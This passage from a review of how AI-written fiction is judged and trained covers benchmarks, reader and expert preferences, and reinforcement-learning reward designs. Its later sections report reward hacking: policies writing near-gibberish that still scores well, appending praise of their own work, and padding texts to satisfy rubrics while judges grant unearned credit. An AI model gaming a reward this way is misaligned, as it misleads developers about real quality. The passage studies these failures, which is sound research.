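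GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart, but it preferred the kind that the experts rejected. In one example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model compares a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version of the scene. Ernaux describes a smart restaurant whose staff looked down on guests who did not order à la carte. The model picks its own version and praises its emotional depth.

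Results on Style Mimic support this explanation. Each pair contains a text by an award-winning author and one by a creative writing student imitating that author, so neither is AI-written. On these pairs, o1 reached 68.7% and o3 67.5%, about the level of the better judges on LitBench and no worse than WQRM. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored just under 50%, so removing AI text from the comparison does not make every model a good judge.

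A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on where the labels come from. On LM Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts, each pair of answers gets one user's vote. If 60% of users would prefer answer A, even a perfect model of majority taste predicts only about 60% of votes on such pairs correctly. LitBench adds up many votes per story and leaves out close results, which makes its labels easier to predict.

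Experts also provide more consistent training data than general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured agreement on writing quality with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.41 among readers with a master's-level training in creative writing and 0.08 among other college-educated readers. The experts' agreement may partly reflect what writing programmes teach. Blind tests have examined whether general readers share the experts' preferences.

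### Trained raters and two AI texts

WritingPreferenceBench uses only AI texts, so none of its pairs compare human writing with AI writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had 20 language models respond to prompts in 51 categories, from fairy tales and poems to product manuals. They first screened out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were similar in length. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

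The raters followed a rubric that reflects a particular view of good writing. Competent but predictable work gets a 2 at most, so a well-made story that does exactly what readers expect of its genre cannot get top marks. The control for length was also loose. Among the English pairs, the preferred texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Ordinary reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7%, and LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The best result was 81.8% on the English pairs, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that reasons before it answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality probably requires explicit reasoning.

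Their data support the warning about reward models better than the remedy of having them reason first. A related model of the same size, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, also reasons first and scored only 56.8% in English. Across both languages, the three generative models averaged about 65%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, another reasoning reward model, scored 44.7% on this benchmark. *RMGAP* (2026) found the opposite pattern on its own writing tasks, where an ordinary reward model scored 67.7% and a generative one 62.4%. What a model learned in training seems to matter more than whether it reasons first.

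The averages also hide some competent judges. With 1,200 pairs, guessing would almost always give a score between 47% and 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% on the English pairs and Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%. The average for ordinary reward models may also contain a mistake, because the English results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a 27-billion-parameter general model are identical to the decimal in seven of eight genres.

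Ying and colleagues put most emphasis on how much scores vary between genres. On Chinese poetry, one reward model got 18.2% of pairs right and another got 81.8%. These figures match 2 and 9 out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs. A model that guessed on 11 pairs would get at most 2 or at least 9 right about one time in fifteen, so a few such extremes are unsurprising across so many models and genres. The scores on English scripts are harder to attribute to chance, because 13 of 14 LLM judges fell below 50%, though that genre also had only about two dozen pairs.

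In 2026 Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on 263 of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, or 57% with a rubric. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. Kimi-K2.6 did this on 11% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%.

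A judge that changes its verdict when the order of a pair is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. DeepSeek's overall 58% therefore combines 50% on the pairs where it contradicted itself with about 72% on the others. Kimi was far more consistent, but its consistent verdicts were right only about 57% of the time. A developer could get better labels from DeepSeek by asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that were the same in both, but would lose most of the pairs.

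### Do the judges favour AI-written stories?

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in whole stories. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of four stories. A model has to pick the best story in each set, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 sets. In the other 509, one story is by a person from r/WritingPrompts, and it is always the right answer.

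Of the existing systems, GPT-4o did best with 66.3%, followed by Grok 3 with 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 56.8%. A widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 32.7%. WQRM scored 24.0%, so its training on edited paragraphs of a few hundred words did not help it choose among complete stories. Existing reward models did significantly worse when the right answer was a human story. One prompted scoring method picked the right story in 94% of the all-AI sets and 54% of the mixed ones.

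The labels explain part of that gap. For 394 of the all-AI sets, four language models ranked the stories and annotators checked the ranking. If the annotators could not decide, the models' ranking stood. High accuracy on those sets therefore partly reflects agreement between one language model and others. For the mixed sets, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it. The researchers dropped the 91 of the original 600 sets that annotators were unsure about and kept the rest, so apparently annotators never ranked an AI story above the human one.

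Readers who didn't know who wrote each story favoured human stories from the same forum much less. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 by models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Readers gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and the other nine qualities showed no clear difference. The newer models may explain some of the contrast with StoryRMB, but StoryRMB also asked annotators to confirm an answer, which probably contributed.

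An LLM judge rated the same stories, also without knowing who had written them, and scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. The bias is clearest for novelty, where the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead and readers put them 0.15 ahead. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for readers, but the judge gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. These scores can't be used to choose between two AI stories. Among the human stories, where the scores varied more, the judge's ratings for surprise had no relation to readers' ratings.

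Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, an open model, so the size of the bias may differ with other judges. The judge gave higher marks for originality to stories with lower perplexity, meaning those whose words it found easier to predict. This may help explain the bias, since it fits the idea that judges reward prose like their own. But if AI stories are both easier to predict and more highly rated, the finding may only be the same bias measured another way.

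The bias reverses when the judge sees a label. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) had 14 AI models evaluate one another's literary passages under true and false labels. A passage did about 26 percentage points better when the label named a human author, whichever model had written it. Human participants in a related experiment were also biased towards human authorship, though less strongly. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to compare writers should hide the writers' names and still check the judge's verdicts on mixed pairs against those of human readers.

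### Training a reward model for stories

Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, which scored 75.0% on StoryRMB. Their first attempt, trained to prefer human stories to AI stories, scored below 30%. They suspect that it learned superficial differences between human and AI language instead of quality. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised human stories perfectly and guessed on the other sets would score about 59%. For the same reason, some of StoryReward's 75.0% may come from recognising human prose.

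For the final version, they built about 100,000 pairs in which the two texts are harder to tell apart:

- In about 30,000 pairs, a language model damaged a human story, for instance by rewriting only the ending, and the original counted as preferred.
- In about 10,000, two models continued the same opening, and the preferred continuation came from the one that had seen what the human author wrote next.
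- About 6,000 pair two human stories from the Chinese website Douban, where the one with more readers counted as preferred.

In the remaining pairs, which were more than half of the total, language models wrote both stories and another model usually chose between them. StoryReward therefore learned from readers' clicks, assumptions about human writing and other models' choices.

The mixture worked reasonably well in a test with human annotators, who ranked 16 stories by Llama for each of about 100 prompts. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. But the stories it selected on StoryRMB mixed very short and very long sentences more than the correct answers did, perhaps because the human writing in its training data does so. A policy trained against this score could learn to vary its sentence lengths without making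 its stories more interesting.

### Learning from people's reasons

A preference label records which text won but not why. A generative reward model trained on labels alone can guess correctly half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to prevent this with 12,000 critiques in which people explained their preferences between two answers from an AI assistant. Another 48,000 pairs, including some from LitBench, have only labels.

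A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a sound comparison should make. A second helper checks the reward model's critique against the list and counts the points it makes correctly (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*). The critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With five key points, a critique that makes three correctly scores 0.75 if it omits the other two and 0.6 if it gets them wrong. The reward model receives 1 plus a bonus proportional to *q* for a correct verdict, and nothing for a wrong one, however good its critique. If all its attempts at a pair fail, it is shown which points it missed and tries again, still without being told the right answer. Because the first helper continues to learn during training, the method can also score critiques of pairs that have no human critique.

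The table shows the percentage of human preferences that Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, predicted correctly. The LM Arena column uses the crowd-labelled part of the Writing Quality Benchmark.

| Training of Gemma 3 | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| DPO on preference labels | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on preference labels | 66.7 | 61.9 |
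| EnGRICH | 69.6 | 65.2 |

On LM Arena, where WQRM performed at chance, EnGRICH scored more than three points higher than training on labels alone. On LitBench, its advantage over DPO is too small to be meaningful. The critiques concern an assistant's answers, which are closer to what LM Arena's users compare than to stories on a forum. The specialised reward models of 2025 remain well ahead at predicting Reddit users' preferences in fiction, with 78% accuracy, although EnGRICH trained on some of the same pairs.

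The explanations improved more clearly than the verdicts. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the reward model's critiques with human ones on held-out answers from the assistant data. Without the bonus for good critiques, 26% of the correct verdicts came with an unreliable explanation, compared with 17% with the bonus.

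## Do ordinary readers and professional writers want the same thing?

When a chatbot writes fiction from a prompt, general readers tend to rate it about as highly as human work, or slightly higher. Trained writers usually prefer the human work by a wide margin. The reward model a developer gets therefore depends on which group they pay to compare stories. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because both liked the AI's prose more when researchers improved it.

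### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested general readers in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026). Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Human authors wrote three of the stories. The other three were AI-generated versions of those, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). The researchers correctly told half of the readers whether a human or an AI had written their story, and told the other half the opposite.

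*If the stories written by AI are more in line* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports that the AI versions scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Readers also gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story, which added about 3% for the AI versions. Every reader saw a label, true or false, saying whether a person or AI had written the story, although Il Foglio calls the readers unwitting. If the two effects simply add up, a correctly labelled AI story would score only about 3% higher on quality than a correctly labelled human one.

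The Villanova experiment used six stories, too few to support a general claim about fiction, however many people read them. Three different human stories might have reversed the result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues guarded against this by giving each reader a random story from a set of 200, which students and ChatGPT had written from the same 100 prompts. The AI at Villanova also started from finished plots, so the experiment mostly compared how well the AI and the human writers told a story, and hardly tested whether the AI could invent one.

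The researchers think readers may have liked the AI versions because they were clearer, stated their themes outright and left less to infer than the human versions. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a preprint on more than 50,000 AI stories with similar findings. The preprint found that AI stories over-explained their themes, kept to tidy, single-track plots and made their protagonists' choices less morally ambiguous than human stories did. A model trained on ratings like those from Villanova might learn to explain its themes even more.

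In two further experiments, about 900 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If random guessing would give 50%, the readers who scored 39% did worse than chance. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* suggests a reason. Its participants, whose texts were not all fiction, found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume the easier text was human. Participants in the Villanova experiments guessed better than others if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew literature well. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (December 2026) reports on the same experiments and adds no new results.

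### Other tests with general readers

In 2024, Haoran Chu of the University of Florida and a colleague had more than 2,000 people read stories by ChatGPT and by human writers, sometimes with false labels about who wrote them. The researchers wrote in Down To Earth that the human stories were generally more "transporting", meaning readers felt more drawn into the world of the story, whichever label it carried.

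Readers preferred AI writing in two informal tests. The novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked readers to rate them without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. In a New York Times quiz that *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites, more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Participants in both tests were self-selected.

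The results that favour AI mostly come from very short texts or, at Villanova, from stories with borrowed plots. Those conditions hide the weaknesses in plotting that the preprint on 50,000 stories describes. Newer models may also write better than the ChatGPT of 2024. Either way, general readers' average preference is small and changes with the choice of stories. A developer training on their votes therefore needs many stories as well as many readers.

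### What trained writers found

The early evidence from experts was much more one-sided. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted a well-known psychological test of creative thinking into 14 yes-or-no tests for finished stories, covering fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professionals' stories.

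A list of failed tests is more useful for training than a vote because it shows the developer what to fix. But in 2023 language models could not apply the tests themselves, and none of the models the researchers tried as judges gave verdicts that correlated positively with the experts' verdicts. Judges have since improved, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 usually agreed with the experts on pairs from the same collection.

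*Art or Artifice?* included no general readers as judges, so it can't show whether they would have disagreed with the writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* had both groups judge the same texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of an award-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what should happen in the excerpt. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without being told which were which. No writer judged their own work.

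In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, used GPT-4o to describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from its description. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

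The table shows how often readers picked the AI excerpt, with 50% meaning no preference.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned models directly, but for the prompted models it gives odds ratios. The published ratios for the fine-tuned models are the squares of the ordinary odds. For example, a 70% share means odds of 2.33 to one, and the paper's ratio is 5.4, which is 2.33 squared. The table therefore uses the square roots of the prompted models' ratios to calculate their shares. On quality, the trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 becomes a preference for human text of a little under three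 to one, rather than the nearly eight to one that the paper describes.

The gap between the groups is still large. With the prompted models, a reward model trained on the writers' votes would steer training away from the AI's usual prose, while one trained on the general readers' votes would preserve it. After fine-tuning, both groups' votes lean in the same direction.

GPT-4o beat graduate students who were imitating an author on request, so the result doesn't mean that it writes better than Rushdie. The students might also write better in their own style.

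### Why the groups disagreed

Both groups judged the same excerpts, so differences in length or subject can't explain the gap in this experiment, though they do make it hard to compare experiments. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) cites several studies in which models fell well behind professional writers, and one that found no significant difference between stories by AI and by average people. That last study used ratings from non-experts and GPT-4, so its result could reflect weaker human stories, less demanding judges, or both.

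Haste, a common explanation for general readers' choices, is less plausible here than it was for the copied summaries of 2019. Every reader had to justify the choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text, and general readers still preferred the prompted AI's writing. They may have put in less effort than the trained writers, though, because they earned about $15 an hour. The trained writers earned $7.50 for each comparison of quality, which is a higher hourly rate unless each comparison took at least half an hour.

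These ratings also don't show how much readers would like a story on a second reading. They may welcome a theme stated outright the first time but find it tedious the next. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to reread both texts a month later, or by asking which one they remember.

General readers seem to tolerate clichés rather than seek them out. Fine-tuning largely removed the clichés and other habits that mark AI writing, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts as AI, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. If general readers preferred easy prose full of familiar phrases, the AI should have lost some of their votes after fine-tuning, but they picked its excerpts more often.

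The trained writers' dislike of AI prose may have been partly prejudice. They saw no labels, but they may have recognised the style, and they chose an excerpt less often the more strongly the AI detector Pangram rated it as AI-written. Three measured features, including the density of clichés, accounted for only about a quarter of that link. The rest could come from flaws the researchers didn't measure, or from writers rejecting any prose they thought was AI-written. If the writers were doing that, fine-tuning won them over mainly by making the AI's prose harder to recognise.

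General readers' votes help to separate these explanations. These readers did not penalize AI-sounding text even before fine-tuning, so making the text sound less like AI should not have changed their votes much. Their preference for the AI text still rose from 57% to 70%, which is good evidence that the prose itself had improved.

### What a label does

In experiments on labels, researchers keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its author. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, which first appeared in The Conversation in March 2025, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 wrote a story in the style of the fiction writer Jason Brown. More than 650 people read it, half of them believing that Brown had written it. Those who knew AI had written it rated it lower but spent as much time and money on it as the others did.

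The penalty for labeling a story as AI-written is hard to remove. Justin Berg and colleagues tried changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the story as a collaboration between a person and an AI, but none of these reliably helped (University of Michigan, *Lit bots beware*). The label lowered ratings even when a person had written the story, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

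A label saying whether a person or an AI wrote a text can affect readers more than the text itself. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people read personal stories, not fiction, and reported how much empathy they felt. They felt more empathy for human stories than for ChatGPT's, by 0.24 standard deviations without labels and 0.60 with accurate labels. When ChatGPT wrote a story in response to the reader's own, readers without labels felt more empathy for it than for another person's story, by 0.47 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference when the stories were accurately labeled.

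Changing the writing won't remove a penalty that readers apply because a text is labeled as AI-written, so developers should hide authorship when collecting votes on pairs that mix human and AI texts. This matters less in ordinary preference training, where the same model usually writes both drafts, so any prejudice applies equally. But people who ask a chatbot for a story know that an AI wrote it, so blind ratings probably overstate how much they will enjoy it.

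### Whose votes should count?

The argument for training on general readers' votes is that these readers are the audience for the stories. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* treats them as broadly representative of the people who buy books. The 28 trained writers all lived in one country and had come through similar programmes, so they may share conventions as well as skill. Wanting a cheerful bedtime story with a clear moral is a legitimate preference, even if a novelist doesn't share it.

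General readers' votes are much harder to learn from than trained writers' votes because general readers agree with each other less. When trained writers judged the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.67, so two of them would pick the same excerpt about 84% of the time. General readers' kappa was 0.12, so two of them would agree roughly 60% of the time. The writers seem to share a standard for prose beyond rejecting whatever sounds like AI. Their kappa was only 0.41 on the prompted excerpts, where they could have agreed on that basis, and it was higher on the fine-tuned excerpts, where that cue had mostly gone.

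Collecting more votes can offset careless reading, but it can't resolve disagreements between readers who want different things. Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, as saying that models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". A reward model trained on the pooled votes of people with different tastes could push a language model in that direction.

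A stronger argument for the writers is that they objected to prose that general readers also turned out to like less than the alternative. A developer who had asked only general readers to choose between human and prompted AI text would have seen 57% choose the AI text and might have left its style unchanged. The trained writers' votes showed a problem with that style, and when fine-tuning changed it, general readers preferred the result by a wider margin than the writers did.

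But the improvement came from imitating books by acclaimed authors, not from training on votes. This result shows that prose with a high literary reputation can please both ordinary readers and professional writers, but a model trained on the professionals' votes might not do as well. A more direct test would train one model on each group's votes and have both groups judge the results.

Sales are another kind of evidence, since buyers spend their own money. In his *News Summary*, Dan Holloway, a novelist who edits news for the Alliance of Independent Authors, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles. In that study, books with signs of AI writing sold fewer copies than the others. Readers may have disliked the prose, but people who generate a book quickly may also spend less on its cover, editing and advertising.

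## How are models trained to write better stories, and how do they exploit the score?

Developers have to turn the votes of general readers or trained writers into a training signal. In 2025 and 2026, that signal usually came from a generative reward model that compares two drafts, or from a judge that marks a draft against a rubric. In several tests, people preferred the trained models to the original models. But the trained models also learned to raise their scores without writing better, for instance by praising their own work or by covering every rubric item in a long, flat text.

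### A reward model that writes its own criteria

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built Writing-Zero to find out whether a model could learn to write well from rewards alone. They took Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning, mostly on Chinese prompts, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The reward comes from a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two drafts. Its instructions contain four general standards: following the request, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The reward model then adds criteria specific to the request. For example, one test prompt was to write a text message to a friend after a break-up, using food metaphors and not mentioning the break-up. Tact would be a sensible extra criterion there. The reward model compares the drafts on each criterion, weights the criteria, and gives each draft a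 score between 0 and 10.

To train the new reward model, the researchers began with 30,000 preference pairs about writing and kept the 10,000 or so with the clearest winners, according to an ordinary reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample judgements for 1,000 of these pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers kept the 500 pairs that Claude got right both times and trained the new model to imitate those judgements. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. It earned +1 when it scored the preferred draft at least two points higher, proportionally less for a smaller lead (0.25 for half a point), and −1 when it scored the preferred draft lower.

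### One draft as the yardstick

The usual algorithm for training a policy in this line of work is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of drafts for one prompt, each draft gets a reward *R*, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more probable and drafts with a negative advantage less probable. Four drafts with rewards of 8, 7, 7 and 6 have advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. When drafts are otherwise alike, a slight bias in the reward model, such as a tenth of a point for an extra paragraph, can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

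GRPO needs a separate score for each draft, but Writing-Zero's reward model only compares two drafts. Jia and colleagues' method, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation, therefore picks one of the policy's 16 drafts at random as a reference and compares the whole group with it. Drafts that beat the reference get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. Each time the prompt comes up again, the reference is chosen from 16 new drafts, so it gets better as the policy improves.

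A random yardstick may be unusually good or bad. If 13 drafts beat it and 3 don't, the advantages add up to 10, which is more than 60% of the group size, so the algorithm skips the prompt. If the split is 12 to 4, the sum is 8 and training goes ahead. A draft that barely beats the yardstick gets the same advantage as one that beats it easily, but the best drafts beat more of the possible yardsticks and so gain the most over many rounds.

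### What Writing-Zero learned

For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with an ordinary reward model and GRPO. WritingBench is a public benchmark in which a language model grades answers from 0 to 10. The in-house score comes from a separate reward model that, according to Jia and colleagues, agrees closely with human judgements. The last two columns show the average length of an answer and of the unnecessary explanation in it.

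| Training | WritingBench | In-house score | Length | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Ordinary reward model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score in the table gave answers that became largely unreadable early in training, yet it scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, which got 8.55. More than a fifth of its average answer was explanation, typically a passage on how well the answer met the request.

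The ordinary reward model had been more accurate than the generative one, picking the preferred text in 65% of pairs on a test of creative writing in Chinese, compared with 57.5%. A reward model's accuracy on finished pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation when a policy is trained against it. But Jia and colleagues changed both the reward model and the training algorithm, so we can't tell from their comparison which change kept Writing-Zero readable.

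People judged Writing-R1 but not Writing-Zero. Writing-R1 was trained in the same way, but from a model that already had supervised fine-tuning. On 166 prompts, people preferred Writing-R1 to the model it started from 47 times and preferred that model 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with the ordinary reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, and that small a margin could be chance.

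Writing-R1 also still explained its own work to some extent. When a user asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, the version trained with the ordinary reward model wrote four cards in different styles and then explained its design. Writing-R1 wrote a single poem, which is closer to what a grieving owner needs, but added five numbered notes on the poem's merits.

### Learning from screenwriters

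Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a storytelling model to continue a plot from character profiles, the story so far and an outline of what should happen next. Their generative reward model learned from more than 4,000 pairs of continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters recorded only which text was better, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasoning. They kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini's choice matched the screenwriter's whichever text came first.

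They used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with extra pairs on which several language models agreed. In this stage they multiplied each reward by a weight that depended on how confident the reward model had been:

| Verdict | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 |

A confident mistake counts three times as much as a confident success, so training focuses on what the model has not yet learned. The finished reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for an ordinary reward model.

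The story writer was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with further training on story text. It was first trained to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward model, which compared its drafts with one chosen at random, as in Writing-Zero. Human annotators compared its stories with other models' on 300 prompts. They preferred its stories to those from the version before reinforcement learning 72% of the time, with 10% ties, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59% of the time, with 15.5% ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model and, unlike the story writer, had not been trained on excerpts from novels in the same format as the test.

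One comparison helps with the question that Writing-Zero left open. The researchers trained a second version with the same algorithm but the ordinary reward model, and annotators preferred the full system 62.7% of the time. The generative reward model itself therefore made a difference. However, the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, since its accuracy of 54.1% is only slightly better than guessing.

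### Quality and constraints in one reward

Many writing requests combine matters of taste with conditions that a judge can check, such as a word limit. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, combines a reward for subjective quality with one for meeting such conditions. Any such mixture is hard to weight. Suppose that a story earns up to 10 points for quality and 1 point for staying under 500 words. An 800-word story with a quality score of 8 then beats a 480-word story with 6.5, and the policy learns to ignore the limit.

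Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, make the constraints outweigh quality. Their reward model writes new criteria for every prompt. For a wedding blessing it chose emotional resonance, originality, brevity, cultural fit and beauty of language. The policy writes six drafts, and each one is up against another draft from the same group. The reward has three parts:

- The winner of the comparison gets 2 points and the loser gets −2.
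- A draft loses 5 points if it starts with a written plan when the task is short, or leaves out the plan when the task is long.
- A draft loses up to 5 points for being too short in a long task or too long in a short one.

A brilliant poem that began with a plan would score 2 − 5 = −3, lower than a poor poem without a plan, which would score −2. The policy therefore learns the right procedure first, and quality decides the ranking only among drafts that follow it. The reward model never sees the plan, so the policy can't win comparisons by writing an impressive outline.

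The 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the share of its short Chinese greetings rated excellent rose from 68% to 94%. Models judged both results, and gibberish scored well on WritingBench in the Writing-Zero experiment, so the five-point gain there is weak evidence of better writing.

Wei and colleagues also call the ability to tell when a task needs a plan "emergent", but the five-point penalty trained the 8-billion-parameter model to make that distinction. Its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 91.4%, which is a useful gain. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse, falling from 65% to 57%.

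### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric reward breaks quality into criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the text meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the text meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone asks for a ghost story set in a lighthouse. Story A is short and frightening, and leaves a lot unsaid. Story B is dull and three times as long, but it touches on everything.

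| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the lighthouse | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives the keeper a reason to stay | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Contains dialogue | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Builds to a surprise | 3 | Met | Met |
| Reveals what happened to the missing sailor | 2 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

Story B wins easily because it meets all five criteria. Its surprise may be feeble, but a feeble surprise counts as much as a chilling one, so the judge scored B correctly.

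The developer could add a penalty for explaining too much. A text that avoids a penalised fault earns that criterion's weight, so with a penalty of weight *w*, A scores (5 + *w*)/(10 + *w*) and B scores 10/(10 + *w*). A wins only if *w* is more than 5, so this one penalty would have to make up over a third of the rubric's total weight.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Rubric rewards can also fail because the judge credits criteria that the text does not meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this failure separately from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in two runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in two others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied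 the same rubrics to the same answers but took no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, start → end | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, range over the run | 15–21% | 19–28% |

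By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that it did not state, and in 29%, the answer merely came close to the required point. A judge of fiction might similarly credit "a surprising ending that follows from earlier clues" when the ending is surprising but there were no clues, or "the brothers' rivalry drives the plot" because the story has two brothers who argue.

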